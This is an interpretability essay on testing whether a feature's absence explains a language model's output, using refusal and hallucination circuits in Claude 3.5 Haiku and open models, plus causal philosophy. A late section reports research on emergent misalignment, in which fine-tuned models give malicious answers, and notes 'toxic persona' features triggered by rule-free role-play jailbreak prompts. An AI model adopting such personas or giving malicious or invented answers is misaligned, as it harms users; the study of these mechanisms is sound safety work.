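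The researcher can then apply the interaction formula to each downstream feature as well as to the answer. Preactivations are better than activations here because a threshold can hide or exaggerate a change. With attention frozen, the direct effects of the injection and the inhibition on a preactivation would add exactly if the model did not rescale the residual stream. Any interaction must therefore come from rescaling or from the later MLPs.

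Repeating the four runs at half strength helps find the source of the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth computation, an interaction is the product of the two changes and the curvature of whatever follows. Halving both the injection and the inhibition should therefore roughly halve their separate effects but cut the interaction to a quarter, from 4 logits to about 1 in the earlier example. If the interaction disappears, the cause is probably a feature that crosses its threshold only at full strength, and comparing the features active in the two sets of runs should identify it.

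## A worked case: why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or declines

In the capital swap, the "California" features are absent because the sentence is about Texas. The absence of the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, is part of the hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues propose that these features are on by default in any conversation with a user, and that the model answers when something switches them off.

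### A refusal that is on by default

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". When asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. This refusal depends on the conversational format. If the prompt is just the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continues with "Pickleball". Pretraining rewards plausible guesses, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for a mechanism that later training had added to prevent guessing.

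The attribution graph for the first word of the apology contains two competing pathways. Features related to sports push the model to name a sport, while "can't answer" features push it to apologise. The evidence that the "can't answer" features are on by default is that they receive input from features that fire on almost any exchange between a user and an assistant. They also receive input from "unknown name" features, which respond to the tokens of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names. On ordinary text, the "unknown name" features fire on surnames of all kinds. Lindsey and colleagues labelled them for their role in the circuit, so the label is not independent evidence for it.

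Lindsey and colleagues then built a graph for the Jordan prompt with "can't answer" as the target, to see what keeps its activation low. They found that features for Michael Jordan himself inhibit it, as do "known answer" and "known entity" features, which fire when a user asks about something the model probably knows. The Jordan features also activate these two groups, so they suppress "can't answer" both directly and indirectly.

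Most of these experiments strengthen a group that is already weakly active instead of starting from zero. Lindsey and colleagues give each group's activation as a percentage of its higher value on the two prompts. "Known answer" is at 28 per cent on the Batkin prompt, and "unknown name" and "can't answer" are both at 10 per cent or less on the Jordan prompt.

### Making the model guess about Batkin

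Without intervention, the model begins its reply about Batkin with "I", the start of the apology, with a probability of 99.7 per cent. If the circuit is right, there should be three ways to make it guess, and all three worked:

- Injecting "known answer" at 5× reduced the other two groups to 13 and 32 per cent. The probability of "Chess" rose to 51 per cent, and that of "I" fell to 9 per cent.
- Inhibiting "can't answer" at −10× made "Chess" the most likely answer, at 39 per cent. "Known answer" and "unknown name" hardly changed, as expected for groups earlier in the circuit.
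- Inhibiting "unknown name" at −20× reduced "can't answer" to 7 per cent, and "Chess" rose to 88 per cent.

None of these features relates to chess. Before the interventions, "Chess" was already the most likely sport, although its probability was only 0.01 per cent. The interventions seem to have unblocked this existing guess, as the hypothesis predicts.

### Making the model doubt that it knows Jordan

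The reverse experiments were less successful. The model normally answers "Basketball" with 99.9 per cent probability. Inhibiting "known answer" should raise "can't answer" and lead to a refusal. At −20×, the other two groups did rise, to 30 and 300 per cent. The model then produced words such as "Hypothetical", "Underspecified" and "Playoffs". The first two suggest uncertainty, but the third doesn't, and the usual apology was not among the most likely replies.

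Injecting "can't answer" directly at 20× worked better. "I" rose to 54 per cent, "Basketball" fell to 34 per cent and "None" reached 11 per cent. These features can therefore start a refusal even about a famous person, but only narrowly, perhaps because the Jordan features were still promoting "Basketball".

Injecting "unknown name" at 20× did not make the model refuse. "Basketball" stayed at 99 per cent, and Lindsey and colleagues report that no injection strength produced a refusal before the model broke down. The next group of features in the circuit, "can't answer", was only at 8 per cent, so the injection had not activated it.

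Lindsey and colleagues describe the failed injection as unexpected, but it may fit the proposed circuit. "Known answer" was still fully active, at 106 per cent, and may have outweighed the input from "unknown name". A researcher could test this by repeating the injection with "known answer" set to zero. If "can't answer" then rose, the original failure would fit the circuit. If it stayed low, the link from "unknown name" would be weaker than the graph suggests.

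### Inventing a publication for Josh Batson

The clearest example of injecting absent features uses a question about Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors. When asked to name a paper by Batson, the model responds that it can't do so with confidence. None of the "known answer" features found on the Jordan prompt is active on the Batson prompt, so injecting them raises their activation from zero.

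At 5×, one of the two opposing groups fell to zero and the other to 10 per cent. The model described Batson as a researcher with several papers, but still declined to give a title. At 15×, both groups were at zero, and the model invented a book on business ethics called "The Batson Principle", although it had been asked for a paper.

The effect grew with strength, as expected from the circuit. At 5×, the model no longer opened with an apology but still declined one clause later, so a test that checked only the first word would have recorded a success. Either the remaining activation was enough to make the model decline, or other features can make it decline after it has started to answer.

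### A wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy

The same circuit may explain some hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, and that this suppressed "can't answer" even though the model didn't know the answer.

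The researchers tested this by inhibiting the "known answer" features. At −5×, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features rose from at most 16 per cent to 63 and 32 per cent, respectively. At −10×, they reached 80 and 57 per cent, and the model produced an apology for being unable to name a paper without more context. The same reply included the claim that Karpathy had written many influential papers, so the model evidently still recognised his name.

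The refusal supports the proposed connection, but clamping at these strengths does much more than remove the natural suppression. Suppose the "known answer" features have an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.5 to "can't answer", so they normally subtract 1 from its input. Setting them to zero would raise that input by 1. Clamping them to −20, which is −10 times their normal value, makes them add 10 instead, which raises the input by 11. Setting them to zero would be the better test here too.

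The model may also have known a suitable paper. In one completion that Lindsey and colleagues print, it qualifies its claim about the ImageNet paper and then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. The mistake may therefore lie partly in which paper the model retrieved first, as well as in its decision to answer.

### What the high strengths suggest

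Here too, the interventions had interesting effects only at strengths well above the features' natural activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

The figures for "known answer" support this. On the Jordan prompt, where this group activates naturally, "unknown name" and "can't answer" are at 10 per cent or less. On the Batkin prompt, injecting the group at 5× still left them at 13 and 32 per cent. The 5× is probably a multiple of the group's activation on the Jordan prompt. Even if it is a multiple of the weaker Batkin activation, the injected group would be at 140 per cent of its Jordan level, yet it suppressed the other two groups less than the Jordan prompt does. The rest of the suppression could come from the features for Jordan himself, which were not injected.

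The experiments also don't show that the model has detailed knowledge of what it knows. Lindsey and colleagues think the circuit may only estimate, from how familiar a name is, whether an answer is likely to be available. That would explain why the model declines to answer about Batkin but guesses about Karpathy.

### Entity features in open models

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), the main precursor to this work, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that fired on one group and not the other across all four types. One feature fired on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

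In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, so the interventions were very strong.

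Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-entity feature reduces attention to the entity's name, particularly in heads that retrieve facts about it. An experiment with frozen attention would not detect this effect. If Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, it could be one of the missing parts of the circuit.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same Gemma features at natural strengths. They first reproduced the published effect on 400 new questions, where strong steering raised refusals from 33 to 79 per cent. They then set the unknown-entity feature to a high value within its natural range at the last token of the entity's name. Refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.2 to 4.2. A value beyond the natural range raised them by 12 points.

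They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones. This produced 12 per cent of the natural difference in refusal rates, and the reverse swap removed 7 per cent. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value of a direction based on the average difference between known and unknown entities produced 89 per cent of the difference. A model may therefore represent familiarity in a way that can trigger refusals at natural strength, even if no single dictionary feature captures enough of it.

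These results seem to conflict with another experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, in which refusals fell sharply after they altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. That change affected every layer and token, whereas Che and Li changed one token at one layer, which could explain much of the conflict. When Che and Li separately tested a direction for refusing instructions, removing it at one site lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45.

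A feature can also detect unfamiliar names without controlling refusals. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a layer-22 feature in Gemma 2 2B that fired on 88 per cent of fake entities and on no real ones. Amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model refused. This resembles the failed "unknown name" injection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the Gemma feature may be too close to the output to affect the decision.

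### Models that answer by default

Refusal may not be the default in every model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. When it didn't know the answer to a question about something older, it usually gave a wrong one. Kazei found features associated with refusals but none that marked invented answers in general, and concluded that this model answers by default. The feature dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the model's activations, so it could have missed a feature that marks invented answers.

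Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5 per cent of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, which looks more like Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour. Kazei suggests that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, determines whether a model answers or declines by default. That is plausible, but refusal rates alone can't show whether Llama has the same suppressing features as Haiku.

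Kazei's steering experiments also suggest that the 54 per cent probability of "I" after the "can't answer" injection on the Jordan prompt may overstate how often Claude 3.5 Haiku would have gone on to refuse. Steering Qwen along one refusal feature changed the first token to a typical refusal opening on all 30 questions, but only about a third of the full replies were refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the opening words without changing any internal state had a similar effect.

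Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a pattern closer to answering by default in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Components in earlier layers tend to build up support for answering, and later ones push towards declining, often too weakly to change the outcome. Amplifying the later components by up to 1,000 times hardly reduced unsupported answers. However, the questions had no definite answer or lacked necessary information, so the models may handle questions about unfamiliar names differently.

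### "I don't know" from a model playing a child

The "I don't know" response can also appear when the model can answer correctly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was told to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It gave an "I don't know" response, though it answers correctly without the persona. In the attribution graph, features for role-playing as a child increase the activity of "I don't know" features.

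Steering one of the child features at 3× made the model say it was five years old when asked its age. This confirms that the feature can make the model play a child, but doesn't test its link to "I don't know".

A second experiment tests an absent feature more directly, using one that represents problems that are hard to solve. This feature is active for the square root of 27 but not for the square root of 25, which the preschool persona answers. Injecting the feature when the persona was asked about 25 made it more likely to decline. The feature is also active when the model plays a graduate student and correctly answers the question about 27, so difficulty alone doesn't cause a refusal. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary and gives no figures for the size of the effect.

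### The interventions compared

All but the last two rows come from Lindsey and colleagues. The row on the preschool persona comes from Anthropic's update, and the row on Gemma comes from Che and Li.

| Intervention | Prediction | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin: inject "known answer" | a guess | "Chess" most likely | "known answer" can suppress refusal |
| Batkin: inhibit "can't answer" | a guess | "Chess" most likely | "can't answer" helps cause the refusal |
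| Batkin: inhibit "unknown name" | weaker "can't answer", then a guess | both occurred | "unknown name" contributes to the refusal |
| Jordan: inhibit "known answer" | a refusal | some uncertain words, no usual apology | partial support for suppression |
| Jordan: inject "can't answer" | a refusal | refusal opening slightly ahead of "Basketball" | these features can start a refusal |
| Jordan: inject "unknown name" | a refusal | still "Basketball" | "unknown name" is not sufficient |
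| Batson: inject "known answer" | an invented paper | declined at 5×, invented a book at 15× | the effect grows with strength |
| Karpathy: inhibit "known answer" | a refusal | refusal at −10× | suppression could contribute to the wrong answer |
| Preschool persona, square root of 25: inject "difficult problem" | more refusals | more refusals | difficulty matters in combination with the persona |
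| Gemma 2 2B: raise the unknown-entity feature within its natural range | more refusals | no clear change | this feature alone has little effect at natural strength |

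## Whether a successful injection shows that the absence explained the output

When Lindsey and colleagues injected "can't answer" features while the model processed the question about Michael Jordan, its most likely first word became the start of a refusal. This shows that the features are enough to change the output at that strength, with the rest of the network in the state this prompt produces, but not that the model originally answered "Basketball" because those features were off.

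The absence explains the output only if two more things are true. First, something in this prompt kept the features off when they would otherwise have been on. Second, the model would have given a different output with the features at the level they would otherwise have reached.

An injection tests neither condition, because it overrides the mechanism that both concern. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) uses causal models in which an equation sets each variable's value from the values of others, and an intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. Clamping does the same to a feature. The researcher can observe the effects of the new value, but not whether the feature could have reached it, because clamping removes the equation that would show this.

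### A toy refusal circuit

Suppose a model answers a question if its answer score is higher than its refusal score. The answer score is 5, and the refusal score is 2 × C, where C is the activation of a "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 1. This feature has a default drive of 4, meaning that it receives 4 units of input from any question. On this prompt, a suppressor contributes −4.5:

preactivation of C = 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so C = 0 and the model answers

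Injecting C at 3 raises the refusal score to 6, and the model refuses. Setting the suppressor to zero instead raises C to 4 and the refusal score to 8, so the model again refuses. In this circuit, the absence of C does explain the answer.

If the default drive is 1.5 instead, injecting C at 3 works as before. But without the suppressor, C reaches only 1.5 and the refusal score only 3, so the model still answers. The suppressor keeps C off, but this makes no difference to the output. The injection succeeds because it sets C to twice the level the feature could have reached on this prompt.

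The final example adds a "say chess" feature that contributes twice its activation to the score for "Chess". The feature has no default drive and no suppressor. Injecting it at an activation of 3 gives "Chess" a score of 6 and changes the output. But no active feature was suppressing it, so its absence does not explain the model's original answer.

All three injections are at strength 3, and they succeed because the output changes at a strength of 2.5, called the onset. A success at 3 shows only that the onset is below 3. The absence explains the output only if the feature's released level, the activation it reaches once the suppressor is gone, is above the onset. The released levels in the three cases are 4, 1.5 and 0, so only the first case meets this condition.

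### Too many absences

Philosophers face a similar problem with omissions. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. They would have survived if the neighbour had watered them, but also if the postman or a stranger from another country had. If this kind of dependence were enough for causation, the flowers' death would have billions of causes. Explaining a language model's output raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since a great many absent features could change the output if injected.

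According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the philosophers Beebee and Moore count the weather as a cause of the flowers' death but not the neighbour's inaction, while others disagree. Halpern and Hitchcock propose ranking possible situations by how normal they are, where "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, which makes causation a matter of degree. If the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, watering them would have been normal, so the neighbour's failure is a cause to a high degree and the stranger's only to a very low one.

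If the "can't answer" features are on by default when a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, their absence is a departure from the norm, whereas a "say chess" feature is normally off. But the norm depends on which texts are included in the comparison. Across all text, including novels and computer code, the "can't answer" features are presumably off most of the time. Researchers could therefore agree on every weight and activation in the network and still disagree about whether the absence is abnormal.

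Halpern and Hitchcock designed their framework to represent such disagreements, not settle them. That is acceptable here because the norm only determines which absences are worth mentioning. Whether C would rise to 4 without the suppressor is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on the norm. But the choice of variables does limit the possible answers. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a campfire can't be identified as the cause of a forest fire in a model with no variable for campfires. Similarly, if a dictionary has no feature for a concept, researchers can't use that dictionary to find out whether the concept's absence mattered.

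### Stating the contrast

Another way to limit the candidates is to specify the alternative to the output. "Why did the model answer 'Basketball' rather than apologise?" is a different question from "Why did it answer 'Basketball' rather than 'Chess'?" A paired prompt makes the contrast explicit. The model apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, so the relevant absent features are those active on the Batkin prompt but not on the Jordan prompt. These include "can't answer" but not "say chess".

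A different pair of questions would give a different list. If the second question were about a chess grandmaster, the "say chess" feature would become relevant, but we would learn little from its absence except that the original question was about Jordan.

In the capital swap, comparison with the Oakland prompt makes the absence of "California" on the Dallas prompt relevant, but nothing in the Dallas prompt appears to activate that feature. The presence of "Texas" better explains the answer "Austin", since Lin could remove that answer by suppressing "Texas" alone. The swap is good evidence about how the model looks up capitals, but it would be misleading to say that the model answered "Austin" because "California" was off.

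A feature's natural strength on a paired prompt can also exceed its released level, the strength it would reach on the target prompt if its suppressor were removed. Suppose C has the weak default drive of 1.5 and receives another 2 from "unknown name" features when the name is unfamiliar. On the Batkin prompt it reaches 3.5, and the model refuses. Injecting C into the Jordan prompt at 3.5 would also cause a refusal. But the "unknown name" features are off there, so removing the suppressor would raise C only to 1.5.

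### Double prevention

The suppressor affects the answer by stopping C, which would otherwise have stopped the answer. The philosopher Hall calls this structure double prevention in *Two Concepts of Causation*. In his example, Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs the target. The suppressor corresponds to Billy, C to the enemy pilot and the answer to the bombing.

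Hall found that people disagree about whether Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing. Billy deserves some of the credit, since the mission would have failed without the shot. But the fight could take place hundreds of miles from Suzy and have no effect on her. No continuous chain of events links the shot to the bombing.

The toy circuit has the same gap. The suppressor's signal stops at C, because C stays at zero and writes nothing to the residual stream. An ordinary attribution graph therefore leaves out this part of the explanation.

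Hall concludes that there are two kinds of causation: production, in which a connected series of events brings about the effect, and dependence, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The features for Michael Jordan may influence the answer in both ways, by promoting "Basketball" and by suppressing "can't answer". The absence of "can't answer" can influence the answer only through dependence.

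Some philosophers deny that dependence of this kind is causation (Hitchcock 2007). Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, replies that the best-known theoretical arguments against counting double prevention as causation apply only to one type, which Skow calls blocking double prevention. Researchers studying a network can measure the dependence without resolving this, and knowing about it is useful in practice. For example, someone who wants the model to invent fewer papers needs to know whether weakening a suppressor would restore the refusal.

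Hall also points out that adding an arbitrary omission to a list of events changes nothing about the events. Likewise, a complete record of the active features on the Jordan prompt would be the same whether the absence of "can't answer" was crucial or irrelevant. To find out which it was, a researcher has to compare that record with runs in which something is different.

### Redundant features and redundant suppressors

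Suppose the toy model has another absent feature, D, that would also cause a refusal if it were on, so that injecting either C or D changes the output. Similarly, in one version of Halpern and Hitchcock's forest model, a fire starts if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. If neither happens, the forest survives because there was no lightning and no match, and it would be wrong to credit the lack of lightning alone. The toy model likewise answered because C and D were both off, so a researcher who injected only C would find only half of the explanation.

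Redundant suppressors cause the opposite problem. If two suppressors each contribute −4.5 to C, removing either one alone leaves C off, so neither seems to matter, even though together they are the only reason C is off.

A test that removes one cause at a time can miss a cause even when that cause alone produced the outcome. Hall describes Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but the bottle would have shattered without her throw because Billy's rock was right behind. In a variant that Hall credits to Stephen Yablo, Billy throws a "Smart Rock" that steers itself and would intervene only if Suzy's throw went wrong. It does nothing when her throw succeeds, but it ensures that the bottle would have broken in exactly the same way without her.

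Backup components in a language model could act like the Smart Rock. If one of them starts suppressing C once the main suppressor is removed, the removal test will show no effect. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity a somewhat restrictive standard for a similar reason. They often see several mechanisms contributing to an output in parallel, so a mechanism can be important even if the model could have produced the same output without it.

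### Ranking the evidence

A successful injection on its own is the weakest evidence that a feature's absence explains an output. It shows that the injection was strong enough to change the output. Control injections can make the result more convincing by showing that the effect is specific to the chosen feature, but they don't show that the feature could have become active without being injected.

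Removing the suppressor is a much better test than injecting the feature, because it lets the model set the feature's activation. The researcher learns whether the feature comes on, how strongly, and whether the output changes. But the researcher has to set the suppressor to zero, not below zero as in the Karpathy experiment. In the toy circuit with the weak default drive, clamping the suppressor to −1 times its value would raise C to 6 and cause a refusal that removal would not.

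Removing a feature also has the advantage that the researcher doesn't choose what replaces it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When they inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, it suggested decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that the model had also represented. Injecting a symptom might have changed the answer too, but it would not have shown which alternative the model had already represented.

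The suppressor may also affect the output in other ways. To check whether the change depends on C, the researcher can repeat the removal while holding C at zero. If the model goes back to answering, C was needed for the refusal.

The most direct test compares the effective injection strength with the strength the feature can reach. The researcher measures C's released level, restores the suppressor, and injects C at that level. This comes closest to showing what would have happened if C had been on and everything else had stayed the same. It is also useful to report the ratio of the released level to the onset, which in the toy circuit is 1.6 with the strong default drive and 0.6 with the weak one.

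The table applies these tests to four versions of the circuit. In the third, the suppressor also contributes 3 of the 5 points in the answer score. In the fourth, the suppressor keeps both C and a second feature identical to C inactive.

| Circuit | Inject C at 3 | Remove suppressor | Remove suppressor, hold C at zero | Inject C at its released level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong default drive | refuses | refuses | answers | refuses |
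| weak default drive | refuses | answers | answers | answers |
| weak default drive, suppressor also supports the answer | refuses | refuses | answers | answers |
| strong default drive, identical second feature | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The ordinary injection gives the same result in every row, so it can't distinguish between the four circuits.

In the third row, removing the suppressor lowers the answer score to 2 and raises the refusal score to 3. C is needed for this refusal, but it would not have caused one if the answer score had stayed at 5. The suppressor explains the answer, but keeping C off is only part of how it produces that answer. Without the last column, a researcher would mistake this circuit for the one in the first row.

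The fourth row shows that holding C at zero can also mislead. The model still refuses because the second feature causes the refusal instead, which makes C look irrelevant. Holding both features at zero would restore the answer. Applying this test to a whole group of related features is therefore safer than applying it to one at a time.

An incomplete dictionary can produce the same outputs as the third row. Suppose C is only half of the refusal mechanism. At its released level of 4, it adds 4 points, and activity that the dictionary missed adds another 4. Removing the suppressor releases both halves and causes a refusal. Holding C at zero restores the answer, and injecting C alone at 4 is not enough to change it. The two cases differ in the answer score, which falls when the researcher removes the suppressor in the third row but stays at 5 if the dictionary is incomplete.

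Removing a suppressor is still an artificial change and, like an injection, could activate a hidden pathway. It would therefore help to also vary the prompt, by asking the same question about people ranging from world-famous to unknown and measuring the suppressor, C and the output each time. If C activates as the suppressor weakens, and refusals begin once C passes the level at which injection began to cause them, the two kinds of evidence support each other. The names would differ in other ways too, so this test can't replace the interventions.

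### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Researchers can learn a lot by steering a feature in both directions, as a study of emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o shows. Emergent misalignment occurs when a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, and the model starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

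Researchers ran 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and compared the activations. They took the 1,000 features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most and steered the original model with each. They then kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

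The downward result is more informative than the upward one. Wang and colleagues selected the ten features for their upward effect, so it isn't surprising that upward steering worked. Downward steering changes a feature that fine-tuning had made more active, so its success suggests that the feature was contributing to the bad answers. However, subtracting a fixed vector can push a feature below zero.

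This is evidence about the feature's presence in the fine-tuned models, and it doesn't settle whether the feature's low activity explains the original model's good behaviour. Wang and colleagues partly explain how the feature could become active. Steering the original model towards it made the model better at predicting all of the bad-advice datasets and worse at predicting almost all of the good-advice ones, so training on bad advice would tend to strengthen the feature. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so this shows that the feature would be active in a different model. It doesn't show what keeps the feature inactive in the original one, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear how fine-tuning activates it.

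They also set the steering strength according to the limit on incoherent answers, not the level the feature reaches after fine-tuning. That level matters because, like C at 1.5 in the toy circuit, the feature can be more active than usual without changing the measured behaviour. When they mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activation rose substantially with as little as 5 per cent bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

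Models can also give misaligned answers when the toxic persona feature is barely active. Wang and colleagues found some such answers in models fine-tuned on text written by people. Most of these models also produced incoherent text, so they may have been failing in a different way.

The original GPT-4o might allow a cleaner test of absence, without fine-tuning. The toxic persona feature responds strongly to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. Researchers could pair such a prompt with a plain version of the same request and look for what determines the feature's activity. They could then raise the feature on the plain prompt to its level on the jailbreak prompt, and lower it on the jailbreak prompt to its level on the plain one.

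*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) extended the work to four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Steering one "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same pool of candidates almost never had such an effect. The feature is evidently powerful, but because steering it produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did, we can't use this result to determine how much the feature contributes to the effect of fine-tuning.

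Vetter and colleagues also found that how well a feature caused misalignment did not predict how well it reversed it. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the features that worked best for misaligning the original model did not consistently realign the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that realignment works best when the feature matches the mechanism behind a particular model's misalignment. Their finding is direct evidence that a feature can be sufficient for a behaviour without being the reason for it.

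In their closest test of absence, they strengthened features that fine-tuning had weakened. One of these features, in Llama 3.1 8B, relates to the model describing its role as an assistant. Strengthening it in the model trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent, or from 55 to 4 out of 240. The feature was more active in a version of the model trained on good medical advice, so we know it would have been stronger if the training data had been different.

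We don't know whether restoring the feature to its level in the well-trained version would be enough to stop the bad behaviour, because Vetter and colleagues searched over a range of injection strengths. Strongly pushing the model to sound like an assistant might override that behaviour whatever its cause.

In Gemma 2 9B trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty reduced misaligned answers from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent. Weakening a different feature, for megalomaniacal declarations, reduced them to about 1 per cent. Since either change alone removes most of the misaligned answers, the success of the first doesn't show that a lack of polite uncertainty caused the misalignment. Lowering that feature in the well-trained version to its level in the misaligned one would better test whether losing it does any harm.

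### What a successful or failed injection still tells us

Many injection experiments are useful whether or not the feature's absence explained the original output. For example, injecting "California" into the Dallas prompt is a good test of the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a representation of the state to find its capital. The absence even helps with this test. Because "California" starts at zero, the researcher controls when it comes on and can attribute the change in the later features to the injection. On the Oakland prompt, "California" is already active alongside many related features, and their effects are hard to separate.

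The conclusion is then about a pathway that the model uses on other prompts, so the most useful supporting evidence comes from those prompts. If inhibiting "California" on the Oakland prompt weakens the "say Sacramento" features, and injecting it on the Dallas prompt strengthens them, the injection is much less likely to have worked by an unusual route. Neither experiment requires a default drive or a suppressor on the Dallas prompt.

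A failed injection is also informative, provided the researcher can show that the feature was on and its immediate targets responded. If the output then stays the same at every strength up to and beyond the released level, the feature's absence probably doesn't explain the output by itself, because the model would have given the same output with the feature on.

A feature whose injection fails may still matter in combination with others. In another version of Halpern and Hitchcock's forest, the wood is so wet that a fire needs both lightning and a match. Dropping a match alone does nothing, but matches can still help cause forest fires. Suppose C and D each add 3 points to the refusal score at their released levels, and the answer score is 5. Injecting either one alone fails, but injecting both raises the refusal score to 6, and the model refuses. If a single suppressor keeps both features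 inactive, their joint absence explains the answer even though neither injection worked alone.

A researcher can follow up a failed injection by adding other features that are active on the paired prompt, or by removing features that might oppose the injected one. In the Jordan case, the failed injection of "unknown name" is good evidence that the model did not answer "Basketball" only because those features were off. But "known answer" remained active, so "unknown name" may still contribute to the decision.
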